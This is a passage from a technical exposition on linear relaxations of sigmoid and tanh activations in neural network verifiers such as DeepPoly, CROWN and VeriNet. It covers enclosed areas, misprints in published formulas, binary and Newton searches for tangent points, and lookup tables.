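If l = u, both lines are the constant s(l). DeepPoly also stores s(l) and s(u) as fixed limits on the activation.

On mixed intervals, these are DeepZ's lines. On one-sided intervals, the chord replaces one of them and halves the area, because the chord is a diagonal of DeepZ's parallelogram. On [1, 2], the area falls from 0.132 to 0.066.

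The chord and DeepZ's lower line give the same minimum for the activation, because both start from the same point at l. The chord gives a tighter bound when other terms in a sum move the worst case away from l. Suppose a verifier needs a lower bound on tanh(z) − 0.15z for z in [1, 2]. With DeepZ's lower line, the worst case is at z = 2 and the bound is 0.532. With the chord, the worst case is at z = 1 and the bound is 0.612, which is the true minimum.

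Some of DeepPoly's bounds are easy to tighten. The choice of line depends only on the signs of l and u, so on [−1, 0.3] the upper line has slope 0.420, although the chord is also sound there and would reduce the area between the lines from 0.66 to 0.33. DeepPoly also keeps the two lines parallel on every mixed interval, which back-substitution does not require. On [−1, 2] the tangent at each end is sound, and using both would reduce the area from 4.54 to 2.97.

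Researchers still build on the rule, partly because it is easy to adapt. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) extends it to attacks that change a network's stored weights. In this setting, the verifier must bound the product of an activation and a weight that is symbolic rather than a known number.

### Misprints to watch for

The papers contain a few errors in these rules. The most serious is in DeepZ's theorem, where the formula for μ₂ lacks a pair of brackets and reads ½s(u) − s(l) − λ′ · (u − l). For tanh on [−1, 2] this gives 1.032 instead of 0.757, which is loose but sound, so a programmer who tested only this example would not notice the error. For sigmoid on [−2, 4], which covers the same part of the curve at a different scale, it gives 0.266 instead of 0.378. The upper line is then 0.11 below the curve at the right end, so any proof that uses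 it is invalid.

A footnote in the DeepZ paper also reverses an inequality in the definition of an S-shaped function. It requires s″(x) ≤ 0 to the left of the bend, which makes the curve concave first and then convex, but the correct condition is s″(x) ≥ 0. Taken literally, the footnote excludes sigmoid and tanh and admits functions such as sinh, for which the minimum-slope rule fails. On [−1, 2], the slope of sinh is smallest at 0 rather than at either end, so the rule's lower line would be at 0.37 at 0, above sinh(0) = 0.

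The DeepPoly paper states the condition correctly when it defines the transformer but reverses it in the first line of the soundness proof. The rest of the proof uses the correct shape. In their survey, Meng and colleagues credit DeepPoly's whole rule to DeepZ, including the chords. DeepZ cannot use those chords because its bounds are parallel lines.

### The measurements of 2018 and 2019

Singh and colleagues compared the two tools in 2019 on two networks that classify MNIST digits, one with sigmoid activations and the other with tanh. Each network had six hidden layers and 3,010 hidden units. Both were trained on images altered by projected gradient descent (PGD), which searches for small pixel changes that fool the network. The comparison used the first 100 images of the MNIST test set, excluding any that the network misclassified.

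| Network | ε | Proved by DeepZ | Proved by DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0.03 | 23% | 80% |
| Tanh | 0.015 | 1% | 94% |

Pixel values range from 0 to 1, so an ε of 0.03 is about 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary greyscale image. DeepPoly was also more than twice as fast, averaging at most 15 seconds, compared with up to 35 for DeepZ. Both tools round their bounds outward to allow for floating-point error, so the difference in speed doesn't come from one of them skipping this step.

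The percentages depend heavily on how the network was trained. In the 2018 DeepZ paper by Singh and colleagues, DeepZ proved 74% of the properties at ε = 0.03 on both a sigmoid and a tanh network of the same size. Those networks were trained with PGD against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. The 2019 paper does not give the training strength. ETH Zurich's SRI Lab, which publishes both tools in a package called ERAN, offers versions of these networks trained at 0.1 and at 0.3, so the later test probably used the weaker training. DeepZ's 1% and 23% are therefore results for two particular networks, and weak evidence of how well it does on sigmoid and tanh networks generally.

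### Where the gap comes from

Unlike DeepZ, DeepPoly uses chords on one-sided intervals and works backwards through the network (back-substitution). Back-substitution doesn't change the bounds by itself. When a neuron's two lines are parallel, both give the same slope, so the choice between them affects only the constant. The final bound then includes μ₂ times the absolute value of the neuron's coefficient, which is what the noise term contributes in a zonotope. In the two-neuron network, back-substitution with DeepZ's lines gives −0.08 again.

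Measurements on ReLU networks are consistent with this. Fast-Lin, an earlier verifier, works backwards through the network using parallel linear bounds, and Singh and colleagues found that it proved exactly the same share of properties as DeepZ.

If every neuron had a mixed interval, DeepZ and DeepPoly would compute the same limits, apart from rounding. The difference between their limits must therefore begin at neurons with one-sided intervals, where DeepPoly uses the chord. Back-substitution matters because it lets the verifier combine that chord with a line of a different slope, which a zonotope cannot do.

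In exact arithmetic, DeepPoly also never does worse than DeepZ on a sigmoid or tanh network. On the same interval, its lines lie on or between DeepZ's, and narrowing the interval only tightens them. This guarantee does not hold for ReLU, where DeepPoly's lower line for a mixed interval, either 0 or z, is below DeepZ's on part of the interval. On one large convolutional ReLU network, DeepZ proved 79% of the properties and DeepPoly 78%.

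Halving the area at some neurons may help explain the gap between 1% and 94%, because a tighter bound in one layer narrows the intervals in the next, and the minimum-slope rule is very sensitive to the interval. If [−1, 2] shrinks to [−1, 1.5], λ′ rises from 0.071 to 0.181 and the area falls from 4.54 to 3.04. Over six layers, such gains can accumulate even at neurons where both tools use the same rule. The 2019 paper does not report how many sigmoid and tanh neurons had one-sided intervals, and it includes no test of DeepPoly without the chord, so its figures don't show how much of the gap comes directly from the chord and how much accumulates across layers.

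## CROWN's tangents and the choice of where to touch

Unlike DeepZ and DeepPoly, CROWN solves for the critical tangents on mixed intervals. These usually stay much closer to the curve than minimum-slope lines, except on long intervals. On a one-sided interval, CROWN's rule doesn't specify which tangent to use, so the verifier needs a way to choose the tangent point. A common method is to minimize the area between the upper and lower lines.

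### CROWN's rule

For sigmoid, tanh and arctan, Zhang and colleagues sort the neurons of a layer by the signs of l and u. On a one-sided interval, they use the chord as one bound and the tangent at any point of the interval as the other. On a mixed interval, they use the two critical tangents as the bounds.

On mixed intervals, the chord appears only in two footnotes, as an option when the critical point is at or beyond the end of the interval. Leaving it out loosens the bounds only slightly in the worked examples. For tanh on [−1, 0.3], the area between the lines is 0.148 without the chord and 0.142 with it. On [−1, 6], it is 13.91 without the chord and 13.83 with it.

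### The 2018 results

Zhang and colleagues measured certified radii, where a certified radius is the largest ε for which the verifier can prove that no allowed change to the image makes a chosen rival class win. No formula gives this radius directly, because a larger ε widens the neurons' intervals, which changes their lines and so the final bound. CROWN therefore searches for it by picking an ε, computing all the intervals from the first layer onwards, and checking whether the predicted class stays ahead of the rival. It then raises or lowers ε and repeats until the steps are small enough.

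The table gives average radii and running times when ε limits the change to each pixel. The MNIST network has three layers of 1,024 neurons. The other has six layers of 2,048 neurons and classifies small colour photographs from CIFAR-10.

| Activation | MNIST radius | MNIST time | CIFAR-10 radius | CIFAR-10 time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.02576 | 1.37 s | 0.00114 | 49.3 s |
| Sigmoid | 0.02122 | 1.76 s | – | – |
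| Tanh | 0.01182 | 1.78 s | 0.00055 | 59.7 s |
| Arctan | 0.01363 | 1.77 s | 0.00055 | 58.0 s |

The CIFAR-10 networks with sigmoid were much less accurate than the others, so Zhang and colleagues left them out.

They say curved activations add about 20% to the running time. That fits the CIFAR-10 times in the table, but on the MNIST network the increase is nearer 30%. The percentage could plausibly fall as layers get wider, because the work of multiplying weight matrices grows with the cube of the layer width, while the number of tangent points grows only in proportion to the width.

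The radii depend on the trained networks, so they don't rank how well CROWN bounds each function. Sigmoid and tanh are the same curve at different scales, so changing the weights and biases of any tanh network can turn it into an equivalent sigmoid network. CROWN's lines carry over in the same way, and the rewritten network gets the same radius. The sigmoid radius of 0.02122 is 1.8 times the tanh radius because training produced two different networks. The order of the radii also depends on how the change to the image is measured. When ε limits the sum of all pixel changes, the tanh network has a larger radius than the arctan network (2.48 against 2.33), the reverse of the order in the table.

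### Why only the midpoint matters

Let m now stand for the midpoint of the interval, (l + u)/2, and write the upper line as U(z) = az + b. The area under it between l and u is

½a(u² − l²) + b(u − l) = (u − l) · (am + b) = (u − l) · U(m)

The slope has dropped out, except through the line's height at m. Tilting a line about its midpoint adds as much area on one side as it removes on the other. The same holds for the lower line, so the area between the two is

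(u − l) · (U(m) − L(m))

The critical tangents of tanh on [−1, 2] have heights 0.463 and 0.092 at the midpoint, 0.5. The area between them is the interval's width times the difference in these heights, 3 × 0.371 = 1.113.

Xiao and colleagues prove the result for functions of several inputs, where a plane replaces the line and the centre of the box replaces m. They use it to bound max-pooling, which outputs the largest of several numbers.

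For a single neuron, this means that the upper and lower lines can be chosen separately, since each contributes its own term to the area. It also means that the least-area upper line is the sound upper line that is lowest at m. No sound upper line can be below the concave envelope at m, so one that touches the envelope there has the least area.

### The least-area line

For the upper line, there are three cases:

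- If the chord is sound, it is the least-area line, as it is the tightest sound upper line at every point.
- If the chord is unsound and m ≥ d*, the envelope at m is the curve itself, and the least-area line is the tangent at m.
- If the chord is unsound and m < d*, the envelope at m is the straight piece from l to d*, and the least-area line is the critical tangent.

Xiao and colleagues give a short argument for the straight pieces. Suppose a sound upper line meets the curve at two points, one on each side of m. Any other sound upper line must be at least as high at both points, and because both lines are straight, it must also be at least as high at m. The critical tangent meets the curve at l and d*, and the chord at l and u.

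Henriksen and Lomuscio (2020) published this rule for the verifier VeriNet in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*. They reached it by calculus. The tangent at d has height s(d) + s′(d)(m − d) at the midpoint, and as d moves, this height changes at the rate

s″(d) · (m − d)

On the concave side s″(d) is negative, so the height falls as d moves right towards m and rises once d has passed it. The best touching point is therefore m if the tangent there is sound, and otherwise the sound point closest to m, which is d*. When the upper line has to be a tangent on a mixed interval, one formula covers both cases:

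d = max(m, d*)

Their paper gives the midpoint as (u² − l²) / (2(u − l)), which simplifies to (l + u)/2.

The rule also saves computation, because a program can check the tangent at m without knowing d*, by comparing the tangent's height at the left end with the curve's. It has to solve for d* only if the chord and the tangent at m both fail. On [−1, 6], the upper line is the tangent at 2.5 and the lower line is the chord. On [−1, 0.3], the upper line is the chord and the lower line is the tangent at −0.35. Neither interval requires solving for a tangent point, but [−1, 2] does for its lower line.

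On many intervals, the least-area rule and CROWN's rule give the same tangent. If l = −u, the midpoint is 0 and both critical tangents have the least area. With l = −1, the critical tangent is the least-area upper line for every u between 0.46 and 1.92. At u = 2, just above that range, d* is 0.458 and m is 0.5, so moving the touching point from d* to the midpoint barely changes the area.

### Comparing the areas

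The table compares DeepPoly's rule, CROWN's with the chord option, and the least-area rule, all for tanh.

| Interval | DeepPoly | CROWN | Least area |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 0.3] | 0.66 | 0.142 | 0.132 |
| [−1, 2] | 4.54 | 1.113 | 1.111 |
| [−1, 6] | 12.33 | 13.83 | 6.07 |
| [1, 2] | 0.066 | 0.042 to 0.109 | 0.042 |

For tanh on [1, 2], the area between CROWN's upper and lower bounds depends on where the tangent touches the curve. The area is 0.109 if it touches at the left end, 0.066 at the right end and 0.042 at the midpoint.

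On [−1, 2] the area between CROWN's lines is a quarter of DeepPoly's, but on [−1, 6] it is 12% larger. If l stays at −1 and u grows, the two areas are equal at about u = 5.5. CROWN's upper line keeps the slope 0.816 as u grows, so its height at the midpoint increases and the area grows roughly with the square of the width. DeepPoly's lines become almost flat, about 1.76 apart, so their area grows only in proportion to the width.

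The least-area rule avoids both problems. On [−1, 6] its upper line is

U(z) = 0.027z + 0.920

This line is 1.66 above the curve at the left end but only 0.08 above it at the right end, compared with 3.95 for the critical tangent. The area between this line and the chord below it is half of DeepPoly's, and the ratio stays close to one half on longer intervals.

A smaller area does not guarantee a tighter bound on the network's output. In the two-neuron network used earlier, CROWN's lines give v ≤ −0.105 and the least-area lines give v ≤ −0.150. Parallel lines of slope 0.582 give a much tighter bound than either, v ≤ −0.429, although they enclose a slightly larger area.

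How the verifier combines the lines also matters. For example, VeriNet carries one expression for each neuron instead of two. It builds this expression from the lower lines and adds an error term for each activation, equal to the largest vertical gap between the neuron's two lines. In effect, this replaces the upper line with a copy of the lower line, raised by that gap.

For tanh on [−1, 2], the largest gap between the least-area lines is 0.678, at the right end. The lower line and its raised copy therefore enclose an area of 0.678 × 3, or 2.03, compared with 1.11 for the original pair. On [−1, 6], the area rises from 6.07 to 11.59. The smallest parallelograms on these intervals have areas of 1.19 and 7.31, so a pair of parallel lines would be tighter for this kind of propagation. Henriksen and Lomuscio's proof of optimality is correct, but it applies to each line separately, and VeriNet's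 error terms lose part of the gain.

### Rules in current tools

The name "CROWN" does not reliably identify the lines a program uses. boundlab, a recent Python library for bounding networks, labels its tanh rule a "CROWN relaxation". On one-sided intervals, the rule follows CROWN's, using the chord as one bound and the tangent at the midpoint as the other, which is also the least-area pair. On mixed intervals, it uses DeepPoly's minimum-slope lines. According to the documentation, this is sound but not the tightest possible.

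The difference is large where mixed intervals are common. On [−1, 2], boundlab's area is four times that of CROWN's critical tangents, but on [−1, 6] it is smaller than theirs. Anyone who uses boundlab as a CROWN baseline is largely measuring DeepPoly's rule on neurons with mixed intervals.

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) departs from CROWN's rule in a different way. It verifies networks that serve as safety certificates for control systems, such as a cart balancing a pole. The network assigns a number to each state of the system. Every state with a number of 0 or more must be safe, and there must always be a control action that keeps the system among these states. To prove this, the verifier bounds both the network and its gradient with straight lines over small regions of the state space,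 and splits any region where the result is inconclusive.

For tanh on one-sided intervals, Vertovec and colleagues use the chord and the tangent at the midpoint. For mixed intervals, they use the tangent at u as the upper line and the tangent at l as the lower line, in formulas given in their appendix without conditions. But the upper line is sound only if s′(u) ≤ k, and the lower line only if s′(l) ≤ k, where k is the slope of the chord.

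The formulas fail on two of the three mixed examples:

- On [−1, 2] both conditions hold, so both lines are sound.
- On [−1, 6] the curve is steeper than the chord at the left end. The supposed lower line rises to 2.18 at the right end, where tanh is 1.00.
- On [−1, 0.3] the curve is steeper than the chord at the right end. The supposed upper line is at −0.898 at the left end, 0.137 below the curve.

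With l = −1, the printed pair is sound only for u between about 0.46 and 3.19.

Splitting the regions shortens the intervals, which reduces the error but does not remove it. Near 0, tanh x is close to x − x³/3. For this cubic, the tangent at u exceeds the curve by (x − u)²(x + 2u)/3, which is negative at x = l when u < −l/2. The lower line fails in the mirror-image case. A short mixed interval is therefore safe only if neither end is more than about twice as far from 0 as the other. If 0 is equally likely to be anywhere in the interval, the formulas are unsound about two-thirds of the time. On an interval of width 0.1, the error is at most about 0.0003, but even an error that small cannot be ignored in a proof.

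This matters because all the paper's experiments use tanh. Vertovec and colleagues report complete certification of six networks. The fastest run took 1.66 seconds, while dReal, a solver for nonlinear arithmetic, took 635 seconds on the same network. The certificates are unaffected by this problem if the released code compares the slopes before choosing a tangent. If the code follows the appendix literally, the certificates are not proofs, but the properties may still be true because slack elsewhere in the bounds can outweigh the errors.

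Their rule for sigmoid does not have this problem. On a mixed interval it uses two lines with the chord's slope, like PaRoT, but keeps them as tangents at −p and p even if one of these points is outside the interval. Both lines are still sound, though the chord would then be tighter on that side. On one-sided intervals the sigmoid rule touches at the end nearest 0 instead of the midpoint, although there is no mathematical reason for sigmoid and tanh to have different rules. For sigmoid on [2, 4], which is the same stretch of curve as tanh on [1, 2], this gives an area of 0.109, while the midpoint would give 0.042.

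*Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) describes the same chord-slope construction for sigmoid. PyRAT, the runner-up in the field's 2024 annual competition, uses it for zonotopes, which need parallel lines. The method finds the points where the curve is furthest above and below the chord, and moves the line to each. The paper explains this correctly in words, but its printed constants are wrong because they halve the distance between the lines once too often and shift the centre. With these constants, the upper line for sigmoid on [−2, 4] is about 0.10 below the curve near x = 1.56, so the verbal description is the safer one to implement.

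The end-tangent rule for tanh is easy to repair. The upper line should pass through the right end of the curve and the lower line through the left end, with slopes

upper: min(s′(u), k)

lower: min(s′(l), k)

Each line is then a tangent if the tangent is sound and the chord if it is not. The same two formulas work on one-sided intervals. The repaired rule needs only the curve's heights and slopes at l and u. It is never looser than DeepPoly's rule, because neither slope is smaller than the one DeepPoly uses. Its areas on the three mixed intervals are 0.33, 2.97 and 6.16. The area is within 2% of the least possible on [−1, 6], but 2.7 times the least possible on [−1, 2]. Closing that gap requires the lower critical tangent, whose touching point must be found by numerical search.

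## Finding the tangent point by binary search

The critical tangent point d* solves the equation s′(d) = (s(d) − s(l)) / (d − l) with d ≥ 0. For tanh, writing c for tanh(l) and multiplying out the fractions turns it into

(1 − c)e²ᵈ − (1 + c)e⁻²ᵈ = 4(d − l) + 2c

The unknown d appears both inside and outside the exponents, and Henriksen and Lomuscio note that the equation has no analytical solution. A verifier therefore approximates d*. It can make the error arbitrarily small, but any error in the wrong direction makes the line unsound. The wrong direction depends on how the verifier draws the line.

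### The search

The tangent at d has height h(d) = s(d) − s′(d) · (d − l) at the left end l of the interval. The point d passes if h(d) ≥ s(l), meaning that the tangent is at or above the curve at l. Since h increases with d on the concave side, points between 0 and d* fail and points from d* onwards pass. A binary search needs one failing point and one passing point to start. For tanh and sigmoid, these can be 0 and |l|, because d* is always between them.

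The algorithm for an upper line is then:

1. Set a = 0 and b = |l|.
2. Let d be the midpoint of a and b, and compute h(d).
3. If d passes, replace b with d. Otherwise replace a with d.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until b − a is below the chosen tolerance.
5. Return b, and use the tangent there.

For tanh with l = −1, the curve's height at the left end is −0.762 and the search starts like this:

| Step | d | Tangent's height at −1 | Result | New bracket |
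|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.718 | passes | [0, 0.5] |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.930 | fails | [0.25, 0.5] |
| 3 | 0.375 | −0.840 | fails | [0.375, 0.5] |
| 4 | 0.4375 | −0.782 | fails | [0.4375, 0.5] |
| 5 | 0.46875 | −0.751 | passes | [0.4375, 0.46875] |
| 6 | 0.453125 | −0.767 | fails | [0.453125, 0.46875] |

The true value is 0.4583. After n steps the bracket has width |l|/2ⁿ, so for l = −1 an accuracy of 0.001 takes 10 steps and 0.000001 takes 20. For l = −500, an accuracy of 0.000001 takes 29 steps. Meng and colleagues mention this logarithmic running time in their survey.

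Each step evaluates s only once, because the slope can be computed from that value. With 20 steps for each of two lines, a layer of 1,024 neurons needs about 41,000 evaluations of tanh, while standard multiplication of two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices takes over a billion multiplications. Recent timings by Zhong and colleagues suggest that the search adds little time. On four-layer networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, plain CROWN took 0.44 seconds with ReLU, 0.46 with tanh and 0.47 with sigmoid.

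### Curves without the symmetry

Starting at |l| relies on the curve looking the same after a half-turn. Zhong and colleagues prove that d* exists and is unique even without this symmetry, for any smooth, bounded, increasing function that is convex to the left of 0 and concave to the right. To the right of 0 the slope is decreasing, so the curve rises by at least (t/2) · s′(t) between t/2 and t. As t grows, the curve flattens out and this rise shrinks to zero. Therefore t · s′(t) also shrinks to zero, and the height at l of the tangent drawn at t approaches the curve's upper limit. Some t must therefore pass the test, and a program can find one by starting anywhere to the right of 0 and doubling.

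König, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks*, search for the touching point by multiplying a starting value by a fixed factor until the tangent is valid. For example, with l = −1, a search that starts at 0.01 and doubles each time stops at 0.64. They report that standard CROWN then uses a binary search to move the touching point closer to 0, but their method omits this step. They describe the validity check as comparing the line with the curve at the touching point, where the two are always equal, but the comparison has to be made at the left end of the interval.

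Branch-and-bound methods, which split a problem into smaller ones, need similar searches for other curves. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) uses binary search to bound sine. Any line tangent to sine between the point found by the search and the bottom of the chosen trough is a valid lower bound.

### Which side of d* is safe

Suppose the search stops at some d close to d*. There are three natural ways to draw an upper line from it:

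- the tangent at d, which is s(d) + s′(d) · (x − d)
- the line through the left end of the curve with the slope s′(d), which is s(l) + s′(d) · (x − l)
- the chord from the left end of the curve to the point at d

The three lines coincide only at d*. At any other d, their conditions for soundness also differ. We assume below that d* is inside the interval, since otherwise the chord over the whole interval is the better upper line.

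The tangent at d is sound if d ≥ d* and unsound if d < d*, because a tangent on the concave side is sound exactly when it passes the test at the left end.

The line through the left end with slope s′(d) is sound if d ≤ d*. The curve's slope decreases to the right of 0, so s′(d) is then at least s′(d*). This line and the critical tangent start at the same point, so the line is never below the critical tangent to the right of l. The critical tangent is sound, so the line is too. If d > d*, the line is flatter than the critical tangent and is below it to the right of l. The critical tangent touches the curve at d*, so the line is below the curve there.

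The chord from the left end to d is sound only if d equals d*. Zhong and colleagues prove that the slope of this chord increases until d reaches d* and decreases afterwards. If d is too small or too large, the chord is therefore too flat and runs below the curve at d*.

The bracket after step 5 of the search, [0.4375, 0.46875], shows all the failures:

| Line | Drawn from d = 0.4375 | Drawn from d = 0.46875 |
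|---|---|---|
| Tangent at d | 0.021 below the curve at −1 | sound |
| Slope s′(d), through the left end | sound | 0.011 below the curve near 0.469 |
| Chord from the left end to d | 0.00015 below the curve near 0.458 | 0.00004 below the curve near 0.458 |

The chord's error is much smaller because its slope is greatest at d*, so a small change in d hardly affects the slope. The mistake is therefore harder to notice in a plot or a random test, but the line is still unsound.

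CROWN uses the second kind of line. In their tables, Zhang and colleagues give the line slope s′(d) and make it pass through the left end of the curve. They write that a binary search can find d, but not that the search has to end to the left of d*. A search for a valid tangent naturally ends on the right, and combining it with CROWN's printed formula gives a line that is slightly too low. For l = −1, the violation after 20 halvings is at most about one millionth, which is too small to see but enough to invalidate a proof.

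The third kind appears in Zhong and colleagues' appendix, which gives the critical tangent as a chord through the left endpoint and the computed point. PANDA checks each finished line at four points. Ignoring rounding in the values themselves, these checks would reject a chord that is too low, so the program has to raise such a chord slightly before it can pass.

### Which end of the bracket to return

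The binary search should return b, the right end of the bracket, if the program draws the tangent at the returned point. It should return a, the left end of the bracket, if the program draws CROWN's line through the left end of the curve. Both choices are sound, but the tangent is better.

With the bracket [0.4375, 0.46875] and u = 2, the tangent at 0.46875 is 0.011 higher than the critical tangent at the left end of the interval and 0.011 lower at the right end. Stopping early therefore gives a different but still reasonable upper line. The area is slightly smaller because the touching point is closer to the midpoint of [−1, 2]. CROWN's line with the slope at 0.4375 meets the critical tangent at the left end and is 0.043 higher at the right end. It is never lower than the critical tangent, so stopping early only loosens the bound.

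A third option works without knowing on which side of d* the point lies. The tangent at d and CROWN's line have the same slope, s′(d), so they are parallel, and the higher of the two is always the sound one. The program can compute both constants and keep the larger:

b₀ = max(s(d) − s′(d) · d, s(l) − s′(d) · l)

The upper line is then s′(d) · x + b₀. If d is to the right of d*, the first constant is larger and gives the tangent, and if d is to the left, the second is larger and gives the line through the left end. The line is sound for every d ≥ 0, so a poor approximation of d* makes the bound looser but cannot invalidate the proof. Floating-point errors in computing the constants still need separate treatment.

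### Better starting points

The bracket [0, |l|] is often much wider than necessary. A verifier normally searches only when the chord is not a valid upper bound, and in that case the tangent at u passes the test. The verifier can therefore start with b = u if u is smaller than |l|.

For tanh and sigmoid, the critical point of the cubic approximation, |l|/2, always passes as well. To prove this for tanh, let t = tanh(|l|/2). The test at d = |l|/2 then reduces to

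t(3 + t²) / (1 − t⁴) ≥ 3 · artanh(t)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. Expanded in powers of t, the left side is 3t + t³ + 3t⁵ + t⁷ + … and the right side is 3t + t³ + (3/5)t⁵ + (3/7)t⁷ + …. No coefficient on the left is smaller than its counterpart on the right, and t is positive, so the inequality holds. Starting with b = |l|/2 saves one step. A verifier can also skip the search and use the tangent at |l|/2 directly, provided that this point is inside the interval.

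For small |l| that tangent is very close to the critical one, but for large |l| the critical point grows only like a logarithm. When l is far to the left, c = tanh(l) is almost −1, and the equation at the start of this section becomes

e²ᵈ = 2|l| + 2d − 1

Since d is small compared with |l|, a first guess is d ≈ ½ ln(2|l|). The table compares the two guesses for tanh:

| l | d* | −l/2 | ½ ln(−2l) |
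|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.244 | 0.25 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.458 | 0.5 | 0.347 |
| −2 | 0.770 | 1 | 0.693 |
| −6 | 1.305 | 3 | 1.242 |
| −500 | 3.457 | 250 | 3.454 |

Substituting the logarithmic guess back into the right side of the equation gives a better guess. For l = −6, one substitution changes the guess from 1.242 to 1.301. For sigmoid, the guesses are |l|/2 and ln|l|.

The search can start from unproven guesses for the endpoints of the bracket, as long as the program tests them. For l = −500, the point 3.45 fails the test and 3.46 passes, so two tests narrow the bracket from a width of 500 to 0.01. Another 14 halvings locate the tangent point to within one millionth, for a total of 16 tests instead of 29.

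### Newton's method

De Palma and colleagues suggest finding the sigmoid's tangent point by binary search or the Newton–Raphson method. Their solver needs the point only when it sets up the problem, not at every iteration. Because d* depends only on l, a program can also store the results in a table.

Newton's method replaces the function h(d) − s(l) with its tangent at the current d and moves to the point where that tangent is zero:

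d_new = d − (h(d) − s(l)) / (−s″(d) · (d − l))

For tanh with l = −1, Newton's method starting at 0.5 gives 0.4596 after one step. The error is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ after the second step and about 2 × 10⁻¹² after the third. Binary search starting from [0, 1] needs 39 steps to narrow its bracket to that width.

This faster method does not keep a bracket around d*, however, so the final value can be on either side of it. With l = −1, the steps above approach d* from the right, where the tangent is sound. With l = −6 and a start at 1.2, the first step gives 1.299, and later steps also stay to the left of d* = 1.3054. The tangent at 1.299 is 0.021 below the curve at the left end. More steps reduce this error but do not move the point to the right of d*.

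Newton's method can also leave the interval if it starts at a bad point. With l = −6 and a start at |l|/2 = 3, h is so flat that the first step lands at −7.8. A common remedy is to keep the bracket from binary search and take a Newton step only if it stays inside the bracket. The program then returns the right end of the bracket as before, or uses the larger of the two constants.

### An iteration that stays on the safe side

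VeriNet uses a different method. Henriksen and Lomuscio start at z₀ = u and repeatedly choose the next point so that the curve's slope there equals the slope of the chord from the left end to the current point. For tanh, if q is the slope of that chord, the next point satisfies

tanh(z) = √(1 − q)

The equation also has a negative root, which is not used for the upper line. For l = −1 and u = 2, the successive points are 0.778, 0.489, 0.4586 and 0.4583.

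All these points are to the right of d* because the chord from the left end is steepest when it ends at d*. This means q is never greater than s′(d*), so the slope at the next point is at most s′(d*). On the concave side, that puts the point at d* or further right. Apart from rounding, the program can stop after any step and use the tangent.

The method converges quickly because the chord's slope, near its maximum, barely changes with a small error in the touching point. The next error is therefore roughly the square of the current one, divided by 2(d* − l). For l = −1, an error of 0.030 at the second step becomes 0.0003 at the third and about 0.00000003 at the fourth. The method is about as fast as Newton's and needs no separate starting guess, but each step requires a square root and a logarithm.

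### Lower lines

For a lower line, every direction is reversed. The critical point d* is between −u and 0, and for tanh and sigmoid it is between −u/2 and 0. A point d passes if its tangent is at or below the curve at u, which is true when d ≤ d*. The tangent is sound at these points, so the program returns the left end of the bracket. The line through the right end of the curve with slope s′(d) is sound if d ≥ d*.

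For tanh on [−1, 2], the lower critical point is −0.770. Starting from [−1, 0], the search tests −0.5 and −0.75, which both fail, and then −0.875, which passes. If it stopped there, with the bracket at [−0.875, −0.75], it should return −0.875, because the tangent at −0.75 is 0.041 above the curve at the right end.

Zhong and colleagues find lower lines by applying the upper-line procedure to the reflected function −s(−x) on the interval [−u, −l]. This avoids writing a second search, which would be another place to return the wrong end by mistake. If the procedure returns the upper line Ũ, the lower line is L(z) = −Ũ(−z). For tanh, the reflected function is tanh itself, so the lower line on [−1, 2] comes from an upper-line search on [−2, 1], with the sign of the returned point changed.

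## Precomputed tables of tangent points

A verifier that bounds a large network many times solves the tangent equation repeatedly for nearly the same end points. It can instead solve the equation once for each end point on a grid, store the tangent points and look them up. The lookup is sound as long as the verifier rounds each end point in the right direction.

### Why a short table is enough

The critical point d* depends only on l for an upper line and only on u for a lower line. Two lists of d* values, one indexed by |l| and the other by u, therefore cover every mixed interval in every layer. For sigmoid and tanh, the second list has the same values as the first with opposite signs.

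With grid points 0.01 apart over a range of 500, a list has about 50,000 entries and takes up 200 kilobytes at four bytes per entry. If d* depended on both ends of the interval, the same grid would need 2.5 billion entries, or 10 gigabytes.

Filling one list with 50 halvings per entry takes about 2.5 million evaluations of tanh. Direct searches for a layer of 1,024 neurons take about 41,000, so the list saves evaluations overall after about 60 layers, or about a dozen images for a network with five such layers. The list also helps on a graphics processor (GPU), because the halvings in a search have to run one after another, while a lookup is a single read per neuron, which the GPU can do for all neurons at once.

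### Building and reading the table

The best-known program with such tables is auto_LiRPA, an open-source library that derives linear bounds for networks written in PyTorch. It is the core of α,β-CROWN, a verifier that won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2024. The library's code for S-shaped functions appears to fill the tables in the function precompute_relaxation and read them in retrieve_from_precompute. The tables probably have a step of 0.01 and a range of 500. These details can change between versions, so anyone who relies on them for a proof should check how the installed version searches, rounds and treats end points beyond the table.

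The pseudocode below uses those settings for an upper line. Here h(d, l) = s(d) − s′(d) · (d − l) is the height at l of the tangent to the curve at d.

```
build_table(step = 0.01, limit = 500):
    for i = 0, 1, 2, ..., limit/step:       (all entries in parallel)
        l = −i · step
        a = 0
        b = 1
        while h(b, l) < s(l):
            b = 2 · b
        repeat 50 times:
            d = (a + b) / 2
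            if h(d, l) ≥ s(l):  b = d
            else:               a = d
        D[i] = b

upper_line(l, u):                           (for l < 0 < u)
    k = (s(u) − s(l)) / (u − l)
    if s′(u) ≥ k:
        return the chord
    i = floor(|l| / step) + 1
    if i > limit/step:  d = u
    else:               d = min(D[i], u)
    return the tangent at d
```

The doubling loop finds a point whose tangent is valid, and the halving loop then moves it towards d*. Doubling takes few steps because even at l = −500 the critical point is only 3.46 for tanh and 6.2 for sigmoid, so b stops at 4 and 8 respectively. The program stores b because that end of the bracket always passes the validity test.

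Two steps in the lookup use the tangent at u. This tangent is sound whenever the chord test fails, so it can replace the missing entry when l is below −500. It also helps when a stored point is slightly too far right and falls outside the interval. On [−1, 0.46], for instance, the true critical point is 0.4583 and the stored one is 0.4622. The tangent at 0.46 is tighter than the tangent at 0.4622 everywhere on the interval.

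For a lower line on a mixed interval, the program tests whether s′(l) ≥ k, looks up u instead of |l|, negates the stored point and uses l as the limit. On [−1, 2], the lookup returns 0.462 for the upper line and −0.772 for the lower line. The exact critical points are 0.458 and −0.770.

### Why rounding outward is sound

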